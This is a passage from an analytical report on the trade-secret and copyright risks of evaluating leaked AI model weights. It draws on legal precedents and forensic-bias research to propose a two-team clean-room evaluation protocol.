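The provenance record, which in a copyright dispute helps show that the evaluating team had no access to the original, makes matters worse for them in a trade secret dispute. Its dated entries show each step by which the secret passed from the thief into the tests. Keeping no record would not help much, because a detailed account of an unreleased model would make a careful recipient ask where it came from.

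The evaluating team could still argue that a particular item was not a secret. If any customer could discover a weakness by asking the public service a few questions, the weakness is readily ascertainable by proper means. That argument is weakest for facts that only the weights or internal documents reveal, and those facts are the main reason to want a leak.

They could also distinguish what the developer knew from what the examining team discovered. The stolen list was clearly the developer's information. But if the examiners found a weakness the developer did not know about by fine-tuning the stolen model, the developer could hardly have been keeping it secret. The developer would reply that the examiners found it by using the weights, which the developer did keep secret. The statutory definitions do not resolve this dispute. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a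 technical survey, counts "capability profiles" and "behavior distributions" among a model owner's protected assets, along with the weights. On that view, almost everything in a functional description would belong to the developer, but the survey is not legal authority.

Anthropic accidentally left its draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable data store, so a person could find it there without stealing anything. US law can still forbid people to use a secret that reached them by accident or mistake, if they learn this before they have materially changed their position in reliance on it. An evaluator might argue that Anthropic did not take reasonable measures to keep the files secret, because it used software that made uploads public by default. If a court agreed, the files would not have been trade secrets, although copyright would still protect their text.

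A company that wins a civil case can get an order against further use, and damages for its losses and the other side's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages. The criminal offence is narrower because, according to govinfo's text, a prosecutor must show that the accused meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and meant or knew that this would injure the owner. That would be harder to show against a charity that publishes its findings than against a consultancy that sells them. A separate offence, economic espionage, covers people who knowingly receive stolen secrets to benefit a foreign government, and carries up to 15 years in prison. A laboratory that studied a US company's stolen weights for another country's government would have to take this offence seriously, even if its purpose was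 safety.

European law treats second-hand knowledge in much the same way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) makes it unlawful to use a secret if the user knew, or ought to have known, that it came "directly or indirectly" from someone who was unlawfully using or disclosing it. The Directive also covers the unauthorised copying of files "from which the trade secret can be deduced". That wording suits weights, since a model's secrets can't be read directly from the numbers.

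The Directive permits people to study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public or lawfully in their possession. An evaluator might argue that the thief made the weights available to the public by posting them. That reading would let anyone legitimize a theft by publishing what they stole, and a court would have to reconcile it with the ban on using secrets that came indirectly from a wrongdoer.

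The European exceptions give evaluators more scope for a defence. Courts must dismiss a claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises, or revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An evaluator who showed that a developer had lied about a dangerous capability could invoke the exception for misconduct. One who found an ordinary weakness that the developer was already fixing would have a poorer case. The outcome may also vary by country, since each member state writes the Directive into its own law. *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) describes protection before the Directive as markedly uneven and examines how far the Directive has brought national laws together.

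### Where the owner's claim may fail

A developer might not own a copyright in its weights, because it is hard to find a human author's creative choices in them. Rader found that 10NES was protectable because Nintendo's programmers had chosen arbitrary instructions and arranged them in a unique sequence. Engineers choose a model's architecture, training data and training method, but an algorithm then sets the billions of individual weights. Their numerical form is no obstacle, since US copyright covers works "expressed in words, numbers, or other verbal or numerical symbols".

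Comparing weights to conventional software does not resolve this. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likens them to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, to argue that constitutional protection of speech applies to them only weakly. But object code can have copyright because it is a translation of what a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original text. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because of shortcomings in copyright and patents. Trade secrecy is likely to be the default for weights too, since their copyright protection is even less certain.

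Legal scholars have recently paid more attention to the related question of whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that they can, because weights are stable files and it should be enough that someone can reconstruct a work from them by any technical means, even if the model's filters normally prevent this. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) accepts that extracting a memorised text shows that the weights encode it in some form, but notes that the US Copyright Office had no case to cite when it declared that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy.

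This dispute matters to an examining team because it could add claimants. If a model has memorised a novel and its weights count as a copy of it, downloading the weights also copies the novel. The novelist might then have a claim against the examiners even if the developer had none. Doubts about whether copyright covers weights do not help a team that uses leaked source code or internal documents, because people wrote those.

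The developer's trade secret claim may also fail because the information is no longer secret. The leading example is a dispute over CSS, the system film companies used to scramble DVDs. Player manufacturers had to promise to keep CSS confidential. In October 1999, a program that could unscramble the discs, DeCSS, appeared on the internet. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, sued Andrew Bunner and other people who had posted the program on their websites.

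By the time it sued in December, the association had found DeCSS on or linked from at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 other countries. Lawyers for the film industry had sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites had complied. Programmers protested the lawsuit by spreading the code further, and some printed parts of it on T-shirts. A trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the code, reasoning that thieves would otherwise destroy any secret by posting it as widely and quickly as they could.

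The Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) held that such an order would not violate Bunner's freedom of speech if trade secret law justified it. The case then went back to a lower appeals court, which decided that trade secret law did not justify the order. In that court's opinion, *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, Premo (2004) found no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program. Premo reasoned that people who republish publicly available information are not liable merely because they know it had an unethical origin, since otherwise anyone who had followed the news of a leak could be liable for telling somebody else about it.

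However, a secret posted online can keep its protection if the publication is so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from the secret may never learn it. CSS lost its secrecy because an eager audience copied it almost at once. LLaMA also spread across the internet within days, and Meta would have had trouble calling those weights secret a year later. By contrast, the anonymous listing that purports to offer an unreleased Anthropic model is for 7.7 terabytes of files, which few people can download and fewer can run. If the files were genuine, Anthropic could argue that its rivals still did not know what was in them.

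The defence therefore gets stronger as a leak spreads, so it is weakest for an evaluator who wants to issue an early warning. It also depends on which facts the evaluator uses. Once Fortune had published Anthropic's main claims about Mythos, anyone could repeat them, but that was not true of everything in the other unpublished files. *Bunner* was also a ruling on a preliminary order under California law, and it does not affect copyright. ReactOS's developers believed that the leaked Windows code was no longer secret, but they still refused to let anyone copy it.

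Whistleblower law protects a narrower set of disclosures. Under the statute's text on govinfo, an individual is immune from US trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers filing the secret under seal in a lawsuit. A developer's employee could therefore give a regulator documents about a dangerous model, but only if the employee suspects that somebody has broken a law. The immunity does not cover giving the documents to an independent laboratory or publishing an evaluation based on them, and it does not excuse breaking into a computer to get them.

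The same chapter has a broader exemption for otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government bodies in the United States. A public agency could therefore examine leaked weights, and perhaps run the whole evaluation, with less trade secret risk than a private team. Copyright would still need separate analysis. If the agency sent its description to private evaluators, they would need their own defence, because the exemption covers only the government's activity.

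## How well do walls between people work where they have been tested?

Clean-room lawsuits give little evidence about whether walls protect people's judgement, because courts compare finished programs and seldom ask what the programmers had come to expect. Criminal investigators and forensic laboratories also try to keep people away from information that could taint their work. Courts have examined some of the investigators' walls in detail, and psychologists have run experiments on forensic examiners.

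### Filter teams

When US investigators seize a lawyer's computer, it usually holds messages they have no right to read, because a client's confidential communications with a lawyer are privileged. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department typically gives such files to a filter team of prosecutors and agents who are not involved in the investigation. The team screens the files and passes on only what is not privileged. It does the work of both the examining team and the reviewer in a clean-room protocol.

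In June 2019, fifteen federal tax and drug agents searched a Baltimore law firm for six hours. The government suspected one of the firm's lawyers of obstructing an investigation into a client. The agents belonged to a filter team based at the US Attorney's office in Greenbelt, Maryland. The prosecutors on the case worked in Baltimore, and nobody could serve on both teams.

The agents copied the lawyer's entire email file, about 52,000 messages. Only 116 of them were to or from the client or contained his surname, as Judge King pointed out in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019). Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting. The filter team's lawyers were therefore reading the confidential papers of their own office's opponents. Under the original rules, the team could also send the prosecutors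 anything it considered unprivileged without asking the firm or a court, and paralegals and agents could make that decision.

King's court, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, took the files from the team and gave them to a magistrate judge. King held that only a court may settle a dispute over privilege, especially when the government has a stake in the answer. He also faulted the magistrate judge for approving the team without hearing from the law firm and before the search, when she could not yet know what the agents would seize. Nobody could undo the team's review, which was substantially finished by the time it handed over the files.

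King listed earlier failures. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, a filter team gave investigators tapes of lawyer-client conversations. In another Maryland case, *Elbaz*, a filter team released thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors, who examined some of them. These cases do not give a failure rate, because published opinions rarely mention filter teams that make no mistakes. They also show that the reviewer's position matters. A prosecutor on a filter team has an interest in both protecting privilege and seeing the investigation succeed, and may take a narrow view of what is privileged.

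Morrison Foerster described the ruling as flatly rejecting filter teams. King's reasoning was narrower, because he also relied on the many unrelated files and the premature approval, not only on the team's divided interests. But judges have since applied the ruling outside law firms. In January 2026 the FBI seized the phone and laptops of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, to find her exchanges with a contractor accused of leaking classified documents. Magistrate Judge William Porter refused to let a filter team search them and decided to review the files himself. He worried that such a team "may err by neglect, by malice, or by honest difference of opinion", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter’s electronic devices*.

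The government objected that an outsider would miss things because the contractor had disguised the classified nature of some documents. A judge, it said, might not recognise a fragment of one in an email from Natanson to her editor. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026) upheld Porter's decision anyway, observing that the relevant documents might number only a handful, against more than a thousand irrelevant ones. The government's concern about expertise was still valid, and independence also caused delay. Porter's review began on May 18, four months after the seizure, according to his order (2026).

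An outside reviewer cannot help if investigators have already read the files. Tucker (2025) reported that a magistrate judge criticised the use of potentially privileged communications in the 2025 case against James Comey, the former FBI director. In an opinion quoted by Lawfare, the judge found no apparent precautions against collecting privileged messages during a search of files from another man's phone and tablet. An agent exposed to the privileged material then became the only witness before the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. A filter team appointed at that point could have removed the messages from the file, but the agent would still have known about them.

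### The prosecution of Oliver North

Prosecutors in the Iran-Contra affair built a much better wall and still lost. In November 1986 a Lebanese newspaper revealed that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Officials had diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, had run much of the operation. Congress wanted to question him while Lawrence Walsh, a former judge appointed as independent counsel, was investigating possible crimes.

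North invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Congress compelled him to testify by granting him use immunity, under which prosecutors could still try him but could not use his testimony, or anything derived from it, against him. A 1972 Supreme Court decision, *Kastigar*, required prosecutors to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources. North testified for six days in July 1987, live on national television.

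Before the immunised testimony began, Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel hurried to record what potential witnesses knew, which lawyers called "canning" their statements. The trial judge, Gesell (1988), described the other precautions in *United States v. Poindexter*. Walsh's office sealed the documents, interviews and leads it had gathered before Congress obtained its first immunity order. Staff who took no part in the prosecution cut references to the testimony out of newspaper articles before the prosecutors read them. The prosecutors had instructions to switch off any broadcast that came near the subject.

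Anyone who overheard something reported it to an attorney named Douglass, who played no other role in the case once the immunised testimony had started. He processed about 75 reports between July 1987 and April 1988. Most concerned a headline or a snippet of a broadcast, and Gesell thought only two or three were significant. In a few cases an employee moved to unrelated work.

The wall deprived the prosecutors of useful evidence that was already public. John Poindexter, North's superior, told Congress that he had destroyed a document in which the president authorised a covert arms shipment. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Walsh's team learned of this only when North described it at his own trial in 1989. No other witness had mentioned it to them in two and a half years of investigation.

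A jury convicted North on three of twelve counts in May 1989. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) set the convictions aside by two votes to one. The appeals court accepted that Walsh had shielded his prosecutors, but objected that many witnesses had been "thoroughly soaked" in North's testimony. One senior Justice Department official had watched it on his office television because he was preparing the Attorney General to testify, and later went before the grand jury himself. A CIA lawyer had videotaped it and annotated the transcripts while helping CIA employees prepare for their own questioning.

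The court worried most about Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor who had testified to Congress before North did. After North's appearance, McFarlane asked to testify again, revised his account in response to North's, and apparently remembered things he had not mentioned the first time. He then became a key prosecution witness at North's trial, and nobody had checked how much of his evidence came from hearing North's testimony.

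Gesell had told witnesses to rely on their own knowledge, and he excused one who said he could not fully comply. He thought a refreshed memory did no harm as long as the testimony was true. The appeals court said that a witness cannot trace every answer to its source, and that the law forbade any use of the immunised testimony, truthful or not. It imagined a witness who has forgotten an event, hears the defendant's immunised testimony from the gallery, and then testifies to what he now "remembers". Even a prosecutor who had not heard the defendant would be using the defendant's words by calling that witness.

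Walsh's wall kept North's testimony from reaching the prosecutors directly, but the testimony also reached witnesses whom the prosecutors then questioned. When Walsh sought a rehearing, he argued that untainted prosecutors must have untainted evidence. The D.C. Circuit called this a "bold proposition" and rejected it in *United States v. L North*.

To satisfy the D.C. Circuit, Walsh had to show that it was more likely than not that each witness had either never been exposed to North's testimony or given only evidence that Walsh had put on record beforehand. Chief Judge Patricia Wald pointed out in dissent that Walsh had summaries, often detailed, of FBI interviews with more than eighty people from well before North testified. But the majority wanted a hearing that compared such records with what each witness had said in court. At that hearing, in 1991, McFarlane said that North's testimony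 had "colored" his own, and Walsh agreed to drop the remaining charges. Poindexter's five convictions were also overturned because Walsh had not shown that the trial made no use of Poindexter's compelled testimony, as Judge Ginsburg (1992) explained in *US v. Poindexter*.

No court found that McFarlane had said anything false at the trial. Walsh lost because a constitutional rule barred any use of the immunized testimony and put the burden of proof on him. A safety evaluation could tolerate more influence than that, but leaked material could still affect it indirectly. An evaluating team might never open Anthropic's leaked draft about Mythos, but ask outside security specialists which tests to run. If the specialists have read the draft, they may recommend mostly hacking tasks, and the team's provenance record would list their advice as independent.

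### Fingerprints and DNA

The appeals court could not measure how much North's testimony had changed what witnesses said. Psychologists can come closer to measuring this kind of influence on forensic examiners by showing them the same evidence with different background information.

Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested whether fingerprint examiners could ignore misleading information in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). Five experienced examiners each saw a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match about five years earlier, without knowing that they had seen it before. A colleague told them that it was the pair the FBI had mismatched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, wrongly linking an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the attack. The examiners were told to ignore this story and judge only the prints.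 Three now said that the prints did not match, one said that there was not enough information to decide, and one stood by the original match.

The instruction to ignore the story worked no better than Gesell's warnings. But the sample was very small. With four out of five examiners changing their minds, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. The experiment also had no comparison group of examiners who saw their old prints again without a misleading story, and some might have changed their minds anyway.

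Dror and Charlton added that comparison in *Why experts make errors* (2006). Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners reversed their earlier judgements on four of the 24 pairs with misleading information and two of the 24 without it. If the information had no effect, at least four of the six reversals would still fall on the misleading pairs about one time in three. The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence that examiners are inconsistent than that context biases them.

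Interpreting a sample that mixes several people's DNA takes judgement, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. Dror and Greg Hampikian tested this in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), using data from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the accused had agreed to testify against the others, and the prosecution needed evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts, who knew this, concluded that they could not exclude one of the suspects as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background, to 17 analysts at another laboratory. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

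This result is striking, but it does not isolate the effect of context. The original analysts worked in a different laboratory, which may have had different rules for reading mixtures, and the study did not randomly assign analysts to learn about the case. The 17 also disagreed among themselves even though they had no background information, so a wall could not have removed that disagreement.

Larger studies, which address the complaint about sample size, have had mixed results. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint examiners from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor-quality print, telling some that it came from a forgery and others that it came from a murder. The story made no significant difference to their conclusions. However, the examiners knew they were in a study, and the murder story gave them a reason to care about the case but no hint about the right answer. Cooper and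 Meterko (2019) reviewed 29 studies across forensic science. Nine of the 11 that tested the effect of information about the suspect or the crime found that it influenced conclusions. Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find bias, and some of the studies used students, but the evidence for the effect no longer comes only from Dror's five examiners.

### Recording a judgement before the context

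Examiners need some context, because comparing two fingerprints means looking at the suspect's. Sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA in 2008, controls the order in which they see it. Before seeing any known person's genetic profile, an analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down which profiles could have contributed to it. The analyst then sees the profiles of known people, starting with those whose DNA is expected to be there, such as the victim, and ending with the suspect. An analyst who saw the suspect's profile first might dismiss a faint signal as noise if it did not fit that profile, or accept it if it did.

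Dror and colleagues (2015) extended the idea to other comparisons and called it linear sequential unmasking. Their version lets examiners revise their first judgement after seeing the reference material, within limits, but they must record the change and how confident they were beforehand. Another person, often called a case manager, withholds information the examiner does not need and releases the rest in order.

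Most of the evidence for this procedure comes from studies of its parts. Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features they saw in a crime-scene print, then compare it with a known print and update their markings. Examiners added or removed features in about nine out of ten comparisons that they declared a match. These changes could be seen only because the examiners had recorded their first markings. The markings do not show whether the known print misled the examiners or helped them notice real details. The study also did not compare their accuracy with that of examiners who saw both prints from the start, as a test of the full procedure would need to do.

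To show what a person thought before an exposure, a record has to be made before it happens. The fingerprint examiners had such a record, and canned statements could have provided one for Walsh's witnesses. Douglass's log carefully documented the prosecutors' exposures, but nobody kept a log for McFarlane. A log also does not remove an influence, so it works best alongside a case manager or judge who controls what people see and gains nothing from the result.

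The simplest protection is a source who never saw the tainting material. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), another case about an immunity agreement, the trial judge had found that the indictment rested entirely on one witness, Wagner. Before he testified, Wagner knew of no information developed in breach of the agreement, so he could not have passed it on to the grand jury. The judge had to establish only what one man had known and when, whereas Walsh called 32 witnesses against North after a week of nationally televised testimony.

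## How would a two-team protocol for leaked weights run?

Nobody appears to have published a protocol that lets safety evaluators learn from leaked weights without seeing them. The one described here is new and combines practices from other fields.

The nearest existing practice covers audits that a developer has agreed to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors of AI companies borrow the "clean team" from company mergers, which reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions that those files could distort. (In software, by contrast, the clean team is the one that has not seen the files.) They also mention having different auditors examine different parts of an audit. A developer that invites auditors in can vouch for the model and set the terms, but after a leak the developer may refuse to help, and the file may not be genuine.

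| Step | Who does it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to take in the file | A lawyer outside both teams | Guidance for firms that come across stolen data |
| Store it in isolation | Examining team | Computer security |
| Check that it is the claimed model | Examining team | Research on model provenance; new to clean rooms |
| Examine it | Examining team | Software clean rooms |
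| Describe what it does | Examining team | Software clean rooms; the limit in bits is new |
| Remove what must not cross | Reviewer | Software clean rooms and reviews of privileged files |
| Hand over the description once | Reviewer | Software clean rooms, with stricter limits on questions |
| Test a lawfully accessed model | Evaluating team and control team | Ordinary safety evaluation; the control team is new |
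| Publish with the provenance record | Everyone involved | Clean-room records and audit reports |

### Taking in the file

Before anyone downloads the file, a lawyer who belongs to neither team decides whether the examining team may have it. If that team is private, the lawyer will probably refuse because of trade secret law. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) discusses a similar problem, in which a security firm buys back a client's stolen data and finds other companies' data mixed in. It advises the firm to set the extra data aside promptly, not to read or use it, and to give it to the police or tell its owner.

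This guidance is not legally binding, and it covers only federal crimes. Still, a firm that followed it would stop where the protocol begins. The examining team therefore needs a specific reason to go further, such as the developer's permission or a public agency's exemption from trade secret claims. Without one, the protocol ends with a report to the developer or the police.

Even that report needs care, because the Department of Justice warns that an owner may see any condition on the return of stolen data as extortion. An evaluator who offers to delete the weights and asks for access to the model in the same letter could give that impression.

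If the lawyer approves, the examiners keep the file on a machine with no network connection and log everyone who uses it. Criminals sometimes booby-trap the data they sell, and some file formats for weights can run hidden code when someone opens the file. A model that can use software tools should also have no network access.

A secure enclave would be stricter than a disconnected machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the enclave's chip encrypts everything in its memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which outsiders can check. With the right software, examiners could question the leaked model without being able to copy its weights. But the paper's trial used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers left larger models, which need many chips, for later work. The anonymous *numbat* listing is for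 7.7 terabytes of files, nearly a hundred times that chip's memory.

### Checking that the file is genuine

A description of the wrong model would waste the evaluators' time or mislead them. When the miqu file appeared in 2024, people tested it before they knew whose it was. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the weights contained evidence of the model's ancestry.

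Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, each with its own weights. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights and normally treats all units alike, so unit 5 in one model doesn't especially resemble unit 5 in a model trained from different random weights. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but not their order.

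The test takes the same layer from two models and pairs each unit in one with a unit in the other to get the best overall match. If one model descends from the other, unit 5 usually pairs with unit 5, whereas the pairing between unrelated models is a random shuffle. Even with ten units, a random shuffle would put every unit in its original place only about once in 3.6 million tries.

Zhu and colleagues measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. They convert this into a p-value for each layer, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least as closely, and combine the p-values. Among 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. For miqu and Meta's Llama 2, the p-value was too small for the computer to store. Two other models of the same size and design had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2, which are ordinary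 values for unrelated models.

The test shows only shared ancestry. Miqu's early testers could have used it to learn that the model came from Llama 2, but not that Mistral had made it, since anyone could fine-tune Llama 2. The test is also easy to evade, because shuffling the units after training hides the relationship without changing the model's answers. The researchers therefore built a version that is harder to evade. It pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of connections, and checks whether the pairings agree. Any such shuffle should move both sets of connections together. This version gives no exact p-value, though its output behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

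Both versions need a second set of weights for comparison, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The examiners can instead compare the file's answers with those of the developer's public service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from two sources and check whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, their test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

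A mismatch does not prove a file is fake. When Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, 11 gave detectably different answers. A genuine leaked file could differ because someone compressed it, as happened with miqu, or because it was saved before training ended, as the *numbat* uploader claims.

For a leak, it is therefore better to test whether two models are related than whether they are identical. *Stemma* (2026) presents a method for someone who can see one model's internal probabilities but only the other's text, as examiners with a leaked file and an account on the public service can. *Witness Overlap* (2026) gives error rates for an earlier test by Nikolic and colleagues that uses only the models' outputs. That test detected 146 of 160 derived models and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. But the unrelated models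 had not been built to pass as relatives. A forger could train an open model to imitate Claude's answers, and a test based on answers might wrongly link such a model to Claude much more often.

An unreleased model has no public service to compare with, so the examiners would need the developer's help. The developer could compare the leaked file with its own. If someone had altered the weights, the developer could use the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which checks whether a model's behaviour reflects the order of the training examples used for the developer's model. If the developer refuses to help, the description has to list the model as unidentified.

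### From examination to handover

Before running the model, the examiners write down what they plan to test. They log every run, including those that find nothing, so the reviewer can tell whether a reported weakness was one result out of five or one out of five hundred.

The examiners describe what the model does in their own words. Their description contains nothing from internal documents and no text that the model generated, since outputs can carry a model's traits into other AI systems. It can be much shorter than Phoenix's description of IBM's BIOS, which had to be complete, because evaluators can begin with a single sentence about where to look.

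The reviewer works for neither team and has no stake in the result, for the same reasons that judges have objected to prosecutors filtering their own office's evidence. The reviewer removes secrets, copied wording, and opinions about how dangerous the model is. Before the examination starts, the reviewer draws up a form with a fixed set of options for the examiners to choose from. This limits how much the examiners can say, which matters for the statistics.

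The reviewer sends the completed form once, on an agreed date, whatever the examiners find. If a form arrived only when the examiners had found something alarming, evaluators who received none could infer that nothing alarming had been found. The reviewer allows no running correspondence like Gary Davidian's with NEC. If the evaluators have to ask something, the reviewer answers in writing and logs the exchange.

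### A medical example at three levels of detail

Suppose the examiners find that a leaked model answers 84 per cent of medical questions correctly in English but only 71 per cent in Swahili. Real models show similar gaps. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages and found that average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. For the five proprietary models, the gap between languages with more digital text and those with less was only 1.9 to 5.5 points. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports a language gap in overall diagnostic performance for every model tested except OpenAI's o3.

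The examiners could describe their finding in three ways:

- **Broad:** "Compare the accuracy of medical answers across languages."
- **Specific:** "Medical answers are about 13 points less accurate in Swahili than in English. The gap is widest for children's doses."
- **Itemised:** a list of 1,000 Swahili questions, marked to show which ones the model got right.

Evaluators given the broad description still have to find the weakness. If they ask the model 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, they have 9,000 answers to grade. But they have learned almost nothing from the description they could not have learned from *HealMed*, and the developer would struggle to call it a secret.

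The specific description cuts the work to 2,000 answers, in English and Swahili. Evaluators who read it also learn what they are supposed to find. When the model gives a child's dose correctly in Swahili but leaves out a warning, an evaluator who expects errors may mark the answer wrong, though she would have accepted the same answer in English.

The itemised list is the most useful for finding the cause. From it, the evaluators might notice that the model confuses two drug names and confirm this in an afternoon. But they could also build a test from questions they know the model will fail, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing the ones that look interesting. The list would also give the developer its strongest legal complaint, because it could only come from running the developer's weights. More detail shortens the evaluators' search but also has more influence on what they test and how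 they mark it.

### How much a description can distort a score

The evaluators can calculate a limit on the part of this distortion that arises when both teams use the same questions, which could easily happen if both choose a public set.

Suppose the test has n questions, drawn independently from all the questions that the evaluators care about. A marking rule gives each answer between 0 and 1. Let Ŝ be the average mark on the test and S the average that the model would get over all possible questions. If the evaluators choose the rule without knowing any results, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two averages differ by ε or more:

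P(|Ŝ − S| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now suppose they choose the rule after reading a description of the model's results on those same n questions. They might decide, for example, that an answer without a warning counts as wrong. If the description carries k bits, there are at most 2^k different descriptions they could have received, and each would have led them to some rule. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of those rules separately. The chance that at least one of them gives a misleading score is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which mathematicians call a union bound:

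P(|Ŝ − S| ≥ ε) ≤ 2^k · 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d, the failure probability that the evaluators will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove the general result behind this: reading k bits about a set of data multiplies the limit on the chance of a misleading result by at most 2^k. With 1,000 questions and a 5 per cent failure probability, the limits are:

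| Bits about the results (k) | Error limit (ε) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | No description |
| 10 | 0.07 | Broad: one line from a menu of 1,024 |
| 100 | 0.19 | Specific: a form with coded answers |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | Itemised: right or wrong for each question |

The menu of 1,024 lines could combine 32 subjects, such as medicine, with 32 kinds of comparison, such as between languages. At the other extreme, an error limit of 0.59 is nearly useless, because with a score of 0.71 the true average could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.

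A third of a page of writing can carry about 1,000 bits, given Claude Shannon's classic estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English and a page of 3,000 characters. Only information that depends on the test results counts towards k, but nobody can say how much of the wording in free prose does. A fixed form gives a definite maximum. If the evaluators ask follow-up questions, Dwork and colleagues show that the bits add up even when each question depends on the last answer, so ten yes-or-no replies add ten bits.

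A score can be unbiased even when its limit is loose, because the union bound allows for the worst case, in which the evaluators happen to pick the rule that this sample distorts most. If they read a full page about the results but mark every answer by a rule they fixed before reading it, the page has no effect on the score, and the limit for k = 0 still applies.

Fresh questions remove this problem because the examiners' results contain no information about which questions the evaluators will draw next. The error limit returns to 0.04 however long the description is. But good questions take time and expert work. *HealMed* took two years and 23 physicians and medical experts, and two bilingual experts checked each translation. Their corrections changed the models' measured accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down, so a hurried translation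 could create or hide a gap of several points.

The English and Swahili scores could each be off by 0.04, so the difference between them could be off by about 0.09. The invented gap of 0.13 is larger than that error, but gaps like those of the proprietary models in *HealMed* might not be.

Fresh questions also can't correct a biased choice of topic. The evaluators could measure the Swahili gap accurately and never find out that the model does worse in Zulu.

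### Testing the lawful model

The evaluating team tests a version of the model that it has permission to use. Before opening the description, each evaluator writes and seals a test plan, so that any later change is visible. Fingerprint examiners similarly record their first judgement under sequential unmasking.

The evaluators also have to confirm which model they are testing. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, froze its register of the models' training cut-off dates before scoring anything, and checked the model's identity before each run. But a DeepSeek model gave three different answers when asked for its cut-off date on different occasions, and at one point the check queried a different supplier's copy from the one in the study.

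The lawful model may differ from the leaked one. The developer may have fixed the Swahili problem since the leak, or its public service may include a medical safeguard that the leaked file lacks. If the evaluators find no gap, they cannot conclude that the examiners were wrong, and they should record the date and version of the model they tested.

Using the public service also lets the developer see the questions. The double-blind arrangement avoids this, if the developer agrees to it. Each side can first supply a mock version of its material so that the other can write code for it. But in the trial with Google's Gemini, some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. Trask and colleagues found that negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code had replaced computing speed as the main obstacle.

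### A team that receives no description

A control team tests the same lawful model, with the same time and budget, but never sees the description. If its members find the Swahili gap anyway, the leak added little. If they miss it but find three other weaknesses that the informed team overlooked, the description may have helped the informed team find one problem while distracting it from others.

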